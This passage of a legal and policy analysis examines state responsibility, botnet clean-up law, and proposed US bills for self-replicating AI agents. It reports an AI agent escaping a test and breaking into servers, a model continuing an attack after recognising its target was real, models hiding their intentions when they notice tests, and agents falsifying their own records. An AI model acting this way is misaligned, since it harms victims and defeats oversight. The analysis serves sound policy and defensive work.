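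NotPetya is the closest precedent for a cyber operation with unforeseen effects. The Russian military aimed it mainly at Ukraine and may not have expected it to stop container ports in other countries. The governments that blamed Russia still held it responsible for this spread. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and cited damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. But Russia intended to release destructive malware. It is less certain how governments would treat a worm that escaped from a laboratory before anyone had decided to use it.

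These statements also have limited legal value, because customary law depends on what states believe the law requires. At the UN in July, Costa Rica asked governments to distinguish technical, political and legal attribution. The statements of 2017 and 2018 were mostly political, since they named a culprit but not the rule it had broken. Britain said that NotPetya showed a disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later its attorney general denied that sovereignty was a separate rule.

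Governments then responded mostly with sanctions and criminal charges against individuals. A state may freeze a foreigner's assets for many reasons, so a sanction is poor evidence that the state thought the law had been broken. Apparently no government formally claimed compensation from Russia or North Korea. If a government made such a claim after an AI agent escaped, and named the rule it relied on, the claim would be better evidence about the law than all the statements about the two worms.

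Proving who is behind an attack has not become easier since. On 13 July 2026, France accused Russia's security service of more than ten years of cyberattacks, and the EU imposed new sanctions on people and organisations that it said Russia used or tolerated. Russia replied at the UN that its accusers had shown no evidence and had ignored the existing channels. France and Germany denied this. Participants in a 2025 expert meeting expected autonomous systems to make attribution harder, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). The leaked exploits behind the 2017 worms were fixed code that analysts could compare. An agent that writes a new attack for each target leaves less to compare, and if it runs on a published model, identifying the model reveals little about who is using it.

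### Due diligence, from Corfu to Tallinn

A state may have obligations to other states even when someone else carries out an attack. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The Court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

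The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows what happens there. But because Albania controlled the evidence, Britain could rely on circumstantial proof if it left no reasonable doubt. Albania kept a close watch on the narrow strait, so nobody could have laid a minefield there without Albania noticing.

The *Tallinn Manual*, which sets out experts' views, applies the same duty to cyber operations. Under the manual, a state must take feasible measures to stop operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. The duty applies even if the state did not know of an operation but should have. However, it does not require the state to monitor its networks or take general precautions in advance.

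Several governments deny that this duty binds them in cyberspace. The United States and Britain said in 2021 that they had not found the state practice needed to establish it, and New Zealand and Israel had expressed similar doubts in 2020. Britain argued that states describe the rule on territory as a non-binding norm. Malawi reaffirmed the "voluntary norm" in July 2026, but South Africa said in the same week that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps". The EU listed due diligence among the fundamental principles and rules of international law, and the African Group also endorsed the principle. But a group of 33 countries, including France and Germany, named state responsibility and due diligence among the areas that states still need to discuss.

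If the United States and the United Kingdom are right, a government that knowingly ignores an outbreak on its territory breaks no general rule of international law. The same gap in coverage would apply to a network of hijacked computers run by people, so it is not specific to AI.

### What a government knows about a TV box

Suppose copies of an agent run on 6,000 cheap TV boxes in one country and disable a water company's computers in another. The host government probably doesn't know about the boxes. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew about mines in its waters partly because Albania watched the channel closely. No government monitors devices in people's homes that closely, so a court could hardly infer knowledge from the number of devices alone.

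Once the victim's government sends the host state a list of the boxes' internet addresses, the host knows about them. On the wider view of the law, it then has to do what it reasonably can, perhaps by asking internet providers to warn their customers or block the traffic. If the agent has moved to 2,000 other boxes by the following week, the host can't plausibly claim that it knows only about the listed addresses, because it knows that an outbreak is under way. It has to make a reasonable effort but doesn't have to succeed. A rich country with a large cybersecurity agency would have to do more than Kiribati, where the official who would write the national position on international law has many other duties.

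Copies on large servers are easier to stop, because a few hosting companies can usually identify the customer and switch the machine off. A government that receives a server's address and leaves the server running for a month therefore has much less excuse.

Ownerless spread also creates a problem because it scatters copies across many countries. If 600 hijacked servers in thirty countries shut down a port, each country hosts 20 of them on average, and its government can say that those servers caused no serious harm. A court could answer that they contributed to a single attack, but neither the norm nor the *Tallinn Manual* clearly settles whether to count the damage by country or in total.

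The hardest question about prevention concerns private laboratories. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, so its tests are not American state conduct. The US government also apparently did not know about the alleged intrusion into Australian government websites at the time. Australia could argue that the US government now knows, from congressional testimony and its own investigations, that laboratories sometimes lose control of their agents, which would support a duty to regulate the next test in advance. International environmental law requires precautions of this kind for dangerous activities near a border, but the *Tallinn Manual* rejects such a requirement for computer activities.

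### A state as releaser, host or victim

In the table, a releasing state is one whose own officials started the agent. The host's duty depends on due diligence being binding, which the United States and Britain dispute.

| Fact pattern | State whose officials released the agent | State that hosts it | State that suffers the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Responsible, including for damage in countries it did not target | Must act once it knows | Can claim reparation and take countermeasures if it can prove attribution |
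| Test escape | Probably responsible if systems stop working, but probably not if the agent only copies data | Not responsible for a private developer's mistake, but must act if it learns of the attack | Has a better claim if the developer is a state agency |
| Delegated task, with an outsider | Probably not responsible for the stranger's instruction | Must act once it knows | Has to find the stranger, and will probably need criminal law |
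| Delegated task, no outsider | Arguably responsible, because the assistant is an official's tool | Must act once it knows | Has an untested claim |
| Ownerless spread | Responsible for the original release, if anyone can prove it | Must act once it knows, but may achieve little | Can ask hosts for help, but has nobody to take countermeasures against |

In the first version of the delegated task, a clerk in a trade ministry asks her AI assistant to find suppliers, and a stranger's message turns it against the assistants of a foreign ministry. The attack comes from a government computer, but UN experts agreed in 2015 that the origin of an attack may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The stranger has in effect borrowed the ministry's equipment. In the second version, the assistant breaks into the foreign ministry because this is the fastest way to get a price list. There is no stranger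 to blame, and the clerk was using the assistant for official business.

A victim state has the weakest legal position when the spreading agent has no owner, because it may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law. If due diligence is binding, it could take them against a host state that knew about the spread and did nothing. Whether the victim may enter the hijacked servers and clean them itself is a separate question about powers to stop an outbreak.

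### Military agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn that governments will build autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks. They found no public evidence that a state had used a fully autonomous one. They thought agents were weakest at the last stage of an attack, where the agent has to decide for itself how to achieve its objective. The worm that Guan and colleagues built has since made full autonomy more plausible, though it ran only on an undefended laboratory network.

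Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would want such agents. The agents could cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water, which would be a strong threat. They could also retaliate automatically after an attack had destroyed the government that deployed them, which might appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into fielding agents before testing them properly. An agent could then copy itself across foreign networks, either after a deployment went wrong or by escaping while still in development.

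The law of state responsibility applies both when a state's agent breaks out during development and when it retaliates automatically. The first case is a test escape in which the developer is a state agency. The second is also the state's act, because officials decided in advance that it should happen, and a change of government does not end the state's responsibility. The remedy is weak, because a state must stop a continuing wrong but may be unable to recall an agent that has spread to thousands of machines abroad. The victim would then have only a claim for money.

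Binding law also applies before such an agent is used. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and most experts think this duty covers cyber weapons. In an armed conflict, attacks must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, so a worm that copies itself onto whatever it can enter and damages what it finds would be hard to approve. The 33 countries that spoke jointly in July regretted that the 2025 working-group report dropped explicit language on the law of armed conflict.

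Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could agree on a ban and make it work. Offensive tools are cheap and deniable, and a state can't let inspectors see its exploits without making them useless. Code also leaks and spreads in a way that uranium does not. These are good objections to a ban that depends on inspection, but they have less force against a rule that makes a state liable when its agent escapes, since that rule applies after the damage and needs evidence about one incident, not a whole arsenal. Dubber and Lazar also urge governments not to give such agents to proxies, who may lack the discipline to control them. Current law gives governments little incentive to follow this advice, because handing an agent to a proxy can make the attack harder to attribute.

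### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. In January, the Federation of American Scientists had listed as a policy option that Washington hold talks with competitors as well as allies about loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure.

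Such a channel could matter legally even if it creates no new obligation. If China tells the United States that an agent is attacking a Chinese power company from servers in Virginia, and lists the servers, Washington can no longer say that it didn't know. The channel would also let a government explain that an attack was an accident before the other side retaliated. But that explanation is also an admission, so a government that expects a claim for damages may prefer to say nothing. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar temptation by promising to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, whereas a channel alone would not oblige either side to use it.

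The UN has a directory of contacts for the same purpose, and EU Cyber Direct expects that turning it into a working crisis tool will be one of the Mechanism's more realistic early achievements. The directory covers far more countries than the channel between Washington and Beijing, which matters if copies of an agent are running in thirty countries. But an adaptive worm can take over much of a network within days, so a government warned through the directory would have to trace the machines and act within hours.

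## Testing the powers to stop an outbreak and clean infected machines

A government that has traced hijacked computers still needs legal authority to change anything on them, because they belong to people who have usually done nothing wrong. Since 2016, American police have had a practical way to get that authority, and they have used it against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals or spies control remotely. In each large clean-up, police found an instruction that worked on all the infected machines, but there may be no such instruction for a worm whose copies change independently.

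### The American remote-search warrant

Until 2016, a federal magistrate judge could generally authorise a search only within her own district. A botnet can have victims in all 94 districts, and the Justice Department warned that some botnets might be "too big to investigate". Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge issue a warrant for computers across the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that the rule applies only if police are investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the CFAA's damage offences, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

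To get a warrant, officers must show a fair probability that the computers contain evidence of a crime or tools for committing it. They normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must also make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, for example through internet providers, though a court can allow a delay.

The rule allows police to search computers and to "seize or copy" data, but doesn't mention deleting anything. Prosecutors argue that malware is both evidence and a criminal tool, so removing it is seizure. Judges have accepted this several times, but they normally hear only the government's side before issuing a warrant.

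Police don't need to name a suspect, so the rule can apply to an agent that spreads without an owner. It fits less well if the original release was an accident, because the damage offences in the hacking statute all require some intent. If a developer proves that its agent escaped by mistake, investigators may no longer have grounds to believe that anyone committed the offence the warrant depends on. A judge faced with a spreading worm would probably let them keep investigating, but the intent requirement could still leave police unable to get a warrant.

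### Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX

Emotet spread mainly through malicious emails and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. Those computers contacted its servers about every 15 minutes. In January 2021, police took over some of the servers and replaced the malware's next update with their own file. The file changed each computer's encryption keys and list of servers, which cut the computer off from the criminals. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight participating countries.

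The file reached American computers slowly. Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, an FBI agent's sworn statement, reports that foreign police had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, over 45,000 of them apparently in the United States. In the first 25 days, under three successive warrants, about 2,000 American computers received the file, or roughly 4 per cent of those identified there. To receive it, a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server. Newman asked for a fourth warrant to continue for another 14 days. Foreign officers had planted the file, and the FBI sought the warrants as a precaution in case a court considered the operation joint.

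In April, police used the same route to remove Emotet from roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. But some of its operators were still at large. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that the botnet was running again almost ten months after the January takedown.

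The FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, a similar botnet, through its own servers, which made infected computers download an uninstaller. Prosecutors filed the warrant application on 21 August 2023, and the operation began four days later, according to Industrial Cyber's *FBI, Justice Department launch multinational cyber takedown of Qakbot botnet*. The Justice Department said the FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States, but this figure doesn't measure how many stayed clean afterwards. The Emotet and Qakbot operations also did not remove other malware that the botnets had installed.

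Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the American government links to China, used a version of the PlugX spyware that could spread on USB drives. The French company Sekoia found its control server in September 2023, and French police controlled the infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. The malware contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it wouldn't affect anything else, then obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The Justice Department says the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

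### Machines in other countries

An American warrant gives the FBI no authority over computers in other countries. The Justice Department (2023) limited its application for the Qakbot malware operation to computers in the United States, but later said that FBI servers had sent the uninstaller to machines in the United States "and elsewhere". Dark Reading's *Sprawling Qakbot Malware Takedown Spans 700,000 Infected Machines* lists France, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Latvia and Britain as partners. Each could authorise action on its own territory. Computers outside the United States and these partner countries may have downloaded the uninstaller without their governments' agreement.

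Cleaning infected machines in another country could breach international law even if it helped their owners. The *Tallinn Manual* argues that police violate a country's sovereignty if they take over a botnet's servers there without the country's consent, because law enforcement is a governmental function. Governments seem to have tolerated the Emotet and Qakbot clean-ups, but they might object to a foreign agency searching their networks for copies of a worm.

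The PlugX operation relied more on national permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that Sekoia's method disinfected machines in ten countries under an agreed legal framework, sending 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Relying on national permission is legally safer, but infected machines in countries that don't join can reinfect machines in countries that do.

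Germany had the technical means to clean infected machines before its law clearly permitted their use. For Emotet, Frankfurt prosecutors relied on a court order described as "hybrid" in slides by Bertram. It combined seizure powers with technical measures and extended to newly discovered systems. Critics argued that the federal police had exceeded their powers. A bill that the German government sent to parliament in June, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would expressly let federal police delete or alter malicious data on other people's computers.

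The bill would require police to get a court order to access data on a private system without the owner's consent. In an emergency a senior official could issue the order, but it would lapse after three days unless a court confirmed it. The order would have to identify the connection or device, which is practical for one hijacked server but much less so for a worm that reaches thousands of new devices each week. The bill would also let police order internet providers to redirect or block dangerous traffic, which may be more useful in an outbreak. The German think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving several agencies overlapping powers without fixing known weaknesses in how they work together.

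Police who need another country to seize a server usually send a request for mutual legal assistance, which that country's authorities carry out under their own law. In 2014, the committee of countries that have joined the Budapest Convention found that replies typically took six to 24 months. The treaty also provides a 24-hour network of contacts who can help preserve evidence quickly, but the network doesn't authorise foreign police to delete anything.

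A state under attack that decides not to wait might plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's articles, this plea excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest against grave and imminent danger and doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. Unlike countermeasures, necessity doesn't require the host state to have done anything wrong, so it is better suited to agents that spread without an owner. A government that removed a worm from foreign servers to restore its water supply might have a good case, unless the host state would have acted promptly if asked.

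### Welchia and private counter-attack

In August 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia, or Nachi, that seemed intended to help. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But it scanned for new machines so heavily that it clogged networks and disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and Air Canada's check-in systems.

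A private person who releases a worm like Welchia generally commits an offence even if he means well. He intends to enter strangers' computers and knows he has no permission, which is enough for the British offence of unauthorised access. Under the CFAA, he is guilty if the intentional access causes damage and loss. He could argue that removing a virus doesn't "impair" a computer, but this would fail if the worm crashed a hospital's server. The CFAA exempts authorised police and intelligence work but not work by private defenders.

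The law is therefore harder on a well-meaning person who releases a cleaning worm than on the engineers in the test escape, who did not intend any intrusion. Those engineers can stop the agent on their own machines at once, but if they go back into the victim's servers to delete copies without permission, they commit a deliberate intrusion. They need the owner's consent or help from police with a warrant.

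Companies do have lawful options. In 2020, Microsoft obtained a court order to disrupt the Trickbot botnet, relying on the CFAA, intellectual property law and tort law. In the delegated task, the chat service can delete the stranger's message without entering anyone's laptop. Internet providers can restrict an infected customer to a short list of safe websites until the customer cleans the device. Anthropic recommends this, and Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* says it worked well against Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers. The restriction doesn't require the malware to accept commands, but the provider must be able to tell which customers are infected.

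### What the clean-ups relied on

The table sets out the technical assumptions behind the past operations and how they might fail against an adaptive worm without a central server.

| Assumption | Where it held | Against an adaptive worm with no server |
|---|---|---|
| Police can take over a server that controls the infected machines | Emotet, Qakbot, PlugX | Fails |
| Infected machines reveal themselves by contacting that server | Emotet, Qakbot, PlugX | Fails, so police must look for suspicious traffic instead |
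| All copies accept the same update or command | Emotet, Qakbot, PlugX, Kelihos | May fail as copies rewrite their code |
| A test on a few machines shows that removal is safe | PlugX | Less reliable, because copies may differ |
| Cleaned machines won't quickly be infected again | Emotet, for several months | May fail if the worm finds another way in |

Investigators can stop a botnet even if it has no central server. Kelihos infected tens of thousands of computers, which passed instructions to one another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI obtained warrants to feed false routing information into the network, after which infected computers communicated only with a dead-end server. This worked because the copies of the malware accepted routing information in the same form. An adaptive agent might detect the change and switch to another communication method.

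Copies of a self-propagating agent may share a weakness, since they run the same model and probably much of the same harness. Police could use AgentWorm's method to plant text instructing the copies to shut down. They would need to know that the instruction wouldn't cause other damage, and a copy running a different model might not follow it.

The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that AI botnets could fight takedown attempts. This warning is a projection, because although experiments have shown adaptive worms spreading across undefended test networks, none has tested whether one could survive an organised takedown.

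Michael Bailey, the security researcher who questioned the device study, told Engadget that a real AI botnet would more likely install a small coordination tool on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, police may still have a channel to intercept. A worm that used stolen accounts at a commercial AI company would be even easier to stop, because the company could close the accounts.

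Defenders may also be able to find infected machines without seizing a server. According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, a worm would have to send files of several gigabytes to newly infected devices, and machines that don't normally communicate with each other would start to. The worm could hide this traffic by spreading more slowly, but that would give police and courts more time.

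### How fast an outbreak could return

Suppose a worm infects 2 million devices, about as many as Kimwolf, and police clean 99 per cent of them. That leaves 20,000. If the number then doubles at regular intervals, the number of doublings needed to restore the original outbreak is:

log₂(2,000,000 ÷ 20,000) = log₂(100) ≈ 6.64

So fewer than seven doublings would undo the clean-up. Cleaning 99.9 per cent would leave only 2,000 devices infected, but the worm would need only just over three more doublings to recover. The doubling times below are assumptions.

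| Doubling time | Infected devices 14 days after the clean-up | Time to return to 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Already back to 2 million | About 7 days |
| 3 days | About 508,000 | About 20 days |
| 7 days | 80,000 | About 47 days |
| 30 days | About 28,000 | About 199 days |

Scripps News reports that Anthropic expects infections to double over days rather than minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm took five days to reach half of its 33 machines, which is roughly four doublings, or one every 30 hours. Emotet's recovery was probably slower. The Hacker News' *Emotet botnet malware* (2022) reports about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries roughly four months after Emotet's return. Even if it had restarted from a single computer, it would have doubled only 17 times, with each doubling taking at least six days on average.

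A court can keep up with some of these rates. The Qakbot operation began four days after prosecutors applied for the warrant, and a worm that doubled every week would grow by about half in that time. Mutual legal assistance is much too slow. A reply that took six months would arrive before the worm recovered only if the worm's doubling time were longer than about 27 days. Preparation can take even longer than the legal process. Almost a year passed between Sekoia's discovery of the PlugX server and the first American warrant.

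A worm that keeps spreading also has to be cleaned up repeatedly. To hold the number of infected machines steady, defenders have to remove half of them in every doubling period. In its first 25 days, the American Emotet operation reached about 4 per cent of the infected machines.

These calculations assume that cleaned devices can be infected again and that the worm doesn't run out of targets. If police also fixed the flaw it used, nearly 2 million devices could no longer be infected that way, and the worm would need another way in. But police have often removed malware without fixing the flaw that let it in. When the FBI removed backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, it left owners to patch the underlying flaws, which isn't possible on many cheap devices.

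### Legal delay or technical limit

Within the United States, the main obstacle is likely to be technical. Rule 41 lets one judge authorise action nationwide within days, but investigators would still need a command that every copy will accept. Across borders, enforcement already falls short because the police who know how to remove the malware may have no power over most of the infected machines. Botnets run by people cause the same problem, but a fast, adaptive worm would make it more damaging.

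An exercise could separate the technical problem of removing a worm from the problem of legal delay. Researchers could release a worm like Guan and colleagues' on a larger sealed network divided into imaginary countries, with a team trying to remove it. The team could act on every machine immediately in some trials, but in others would have to wait a realistic time for warrants and foreign permission. If the worm survived only when the team had to wait, the delay would be the problem, but if it survived even when the team needed no permission, faster legal procedures wouldn't be enough.

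Police could also publish when they had a working removal method in past operations, when each country allowed them to use it, and how many cleaned machines were infected again a month later. The published totals for Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX mostly count machines that police identified, sent a command to or cleaned once, so they don't measure how long a clean-up lasts.

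## Testing proposed changes to the law

Faster warrants would help police clean up after an outbreak, but they wouldn't make a developer responsible for an agent that escaped by accident. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that might do so.

A new law is worth passing only if it covers a situation that existing law does not. It should also be enforceable, without restricting lawful research or ordinary agents. These aims conflict. For example, a ban on every agent that can hack would prevent most test escapes, but companies would lose a way to find weaknesses in their own systems, and criminals with downloaded models would ignore the ban.

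### What Hawley and Murphy propose

MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply provisions of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack but didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA offence.

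News reports disagree about whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as not passed by Congress. Its prospects look poor. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans at Hawley's September hearing were closer to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

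The operator offence would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a test escape, which is that the CFAA's existing reckless damage offence requires the defendant to have intended the access. The bill apparently requires only that the operator knowingly ran the agent. The bill also covers loss without damage, and the cost of investigating the break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as loss even if a court found that OpenAI's agents had damaged nothing there.

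Much depends on whether the word "recklessly" describes the operator or the agent. If it describes the operator, a prosecutor has to show that the operator knew of a substantial risk and ran the agent anyway. OpenAI's escape in May would be strong evidence of that, but engineers who had received no warning would not be guilty. If it describes the agent, a court would need a standard of recklessness for software, and an operator could be guilty even after taking every precaution.

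The second reading comes close to an argument by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ohm told senators that accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent." He is right about an employee who knew what he was doing, but the comparison leaves out the employer, who might have known nothing and is the one facing prosecution under this bill. Congress could settle the matter by requiring prosecutors to prove that the operator was reckless.

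The developer's duty rests on "reason to know," a standard close to ordinary carelessness, which American criminal law punishes only occasionally. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had described a stricter standard in a newspaper article a few days earlier, one that would let prosecutors charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime. That standard would protect careless developers from prison, but it would also reward companies for not testing their models, since they might then never learn that their agents are capable of crime. Congress could require knowledge for a criminal conviction and let victims sue a developer that merely had reason to know.

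Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or face prison. There is some precedent for punishing an executive who did not personally commit the offense. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem, but his fine was $250. Judges are likely to want much more evidence of personal fault before imprisoning anyone.

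### The bill and the four fact patterns

The table assumes that "recklessly" describes the operator.

| Fact pattern | What the bill adds to the CFAA | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Possibly a case against the model's developer, since the man is already guilty | A culprit who can't pay his victims |
| Test escape | An offence for a developer that ignored warnings, and liability for unreasonable safeguards | A careful developer whose barrier fails unexpectedly |
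| Delegated task, with an outsider | Possibly a claim against the assistant's developer for unsafe default settings | A stranger whom nobody can identify |
| Delegated task, no outsider | The same claim, and an offence for a user who ignores clear signs of a break-in | Users and developers with no reason to expect one |
| Ownerless spread | An offence for someone who recklessly let the first copy out | Finding that person and stopping the copies |

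Under the bill, someone who accidentally released the first copy of an agent that now spreads without an owner could now be guilty, but investigators would still have to find him and prove he did it. The attorneys general could not use their new powers against the copies, because a court order can't by itself stop software running on a stranger's machine. Suing the model's developer wouldn't help either if the weights are public.

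The owners of hijacked machines are not operators, because they don't knowingly run the agent. This could become less clear if an internet provider tells an owner that her TV box is attacking other computers and she leaves it plugged in. The bill should still exclude her, because requiring the provider to restrict her connection would work better than threatening her with prison.

The bill could still help with ownerless spread by making search warrants available in more cases. If Congress put the operator offence in section 1030(a)(5), alongside the damage offences, police could also get a nationwide warrant to clean infected computers after a reckless escape. A warrant after an entirely innocent escape would require a separate change to the rule on warrants.

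The bill would help victims less than its publicity suggests if Congress keeps the CFAA's limits on civil claims. The 40,000 owners who each paid $60 to remove a worm would still fall below the $5,000 threshold, and the ban on suits over negligently designed software would conflict with the new duty to build in safeguards. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. The statute already lets victims sue, so removing these two limits would matter more than announcing a new right.

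The power to seek court orders may also become available later than its supporters hope. An attempt to commit a crime normally requires an intention to commit it, so running a badly isolated test is not an attempted hack if nobody expects the agent to escape. An attorney general could probably seek an order only after a first break-in, to prevent another one.

The bill also has to avoid criminalising the ordinary use of agents. A shopping assistant that visits a website against the owner's wishes may cost the owner money, but the judges in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity worried about criminalising shoppers. If the operator offence applied only where an agent bypassed a password or similar barrier, or exploited a software flaw, it would cover the 2026 break-ins but not price comparisons.

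### Requiring agents to obey the law

The Hawley-Murphy bill punishes people for what agents do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose putting legal duties on the agents themselves. Developers would design agents to serve their users but refuse to break the law, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary because language models can read and reason about laws as written.

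Hacking statutes currently apply only to people and organisations, so an AI agent can't break them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* therefore proposes making agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. It compares this with a simpler rule, which would treat an agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. California law already uses a version of the simpler rule to define reportable incidents.

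The choice between them matters for vicarious liability, which currently doesn't cover agents because software can't commit a tort. If the law gave agents duties, a court could find that an agent had breached one and then decide whether its developer should pay. Under the simpler rule, a legislature could make the developer liable by statute without creating a new kind of legal actor. In both cases the statute would have to specify who pays, since an agent has no money.

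Law-following design would help most with a delegated task that involves no outsider. For example, an agent asked to find cheaper suppliers would give up a route that required breaking into somebody's server. The design might also have stopped some of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, as a law-following agent should. Opus 4.7 recognised the same thing but carried on. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and an agent that makes such a mistake can break the law while trying to obey it.

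The requirement would complicate security testing. Developers remove safeguards to find out how well a model can hack, and a model that refuses to attack anything that looks real may also refuse a realistic exercise. The developer would then underestimate what the model could do for a criminal. Developers would lose less information under a narrower rule that lets a test agent attack only machines on an approved list. Software that the agent cannot alter should also enforce the list, because the agent may misjudge where it is.

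The proposal does little to stop someone who releases an agent deliberately, because that person can retrain an open-weight model to ignore the law. It also does not stop copies that are already spreading without an owner.

Enforcement is difficult even when the developer is willing to comply. A regulator could test agents by giving them chances to commit crimes, but LaCasse reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, warns that models are getting better at noticing such tests and may hide their intentions. An agent that passed might have obeyed the law only because it noticed the test. The proposal is therefore more useful as a standard for designing and buying agents than as a guarantee of lawful behavior that a regulator could certify.

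### Logs and traceable agents

Lawmakers could require operators to keep records without first deciding what an agent is. For each action, the operator would record the time, the instruction, the command, the machine affected, the model version and the company responsible. Roll Call reports that Hobbhahn also wants developers to preserve an agent's written reasoning. Another witness, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that guidance from federal cybersecurity and security agencies already suggests that companies will be expected to monitor and explain what their agents do.

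Records would help most after an agent escapes from a test. They could show when engineers first saw that the agent had left the network, which may decide whether leaving it running was a crime. Agents can falsify their own records, so a gateway that the agent can't alter should keep a second record of every outgoing connection. Investigators could then compare the two.

Companies might respond to a logging requirement by recording less, since logs can also help a plaintiff. Congress could borrow a rule from the European product liability directive and let a court presume that a product was defective if its developer fails to produce its records. Someone also has to read the logs, because a warning may go unread for weeks if the law only requires storage.

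In the delegated task, a log of changes to the shop owner's assistant would point to the stranger's message, but it would also contain the owner's private messages and perhaps her passwords. For consumer assistants, it would be safer to keep the log on the owner's device, record changes to settings rather than whole conversations, and delete old entries after a fixed time.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would address part of the traceability problem. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Under the June draft, the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of companies that sell agent software, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. People could use the registry to run agents securely and establish that a human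 owns them.

However, Warner designed much of the bill for another purpose. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes aims that include consumer choice and fair competition, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) sets out how individuals could appoint agents to act for them online. That design suits the shop owner's assistant, but not an agent in a developer's laboratory or a worm, which a criminal won't register.

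A registry could still help defenders indirectly, because a website could refuse agents that don't identify themselves. This would do little against an agent that spreads by breaking in, since it gets access without permission. A mark in the software can't reliably identify an adaptive worm either, because the worm can rewrite the code that contains the mark. When a spreading agent has no owner, the most useful records are those of the hosting company or internet provider that carried the first copy, and a rule on agents may not cover those companies.

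### Paying victims and halting a model

Other proposals deal with problems that neither punishment nor better records would solve. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help a victim who can identify a solvent developer, but not someone attacked by an agent with no known owner.

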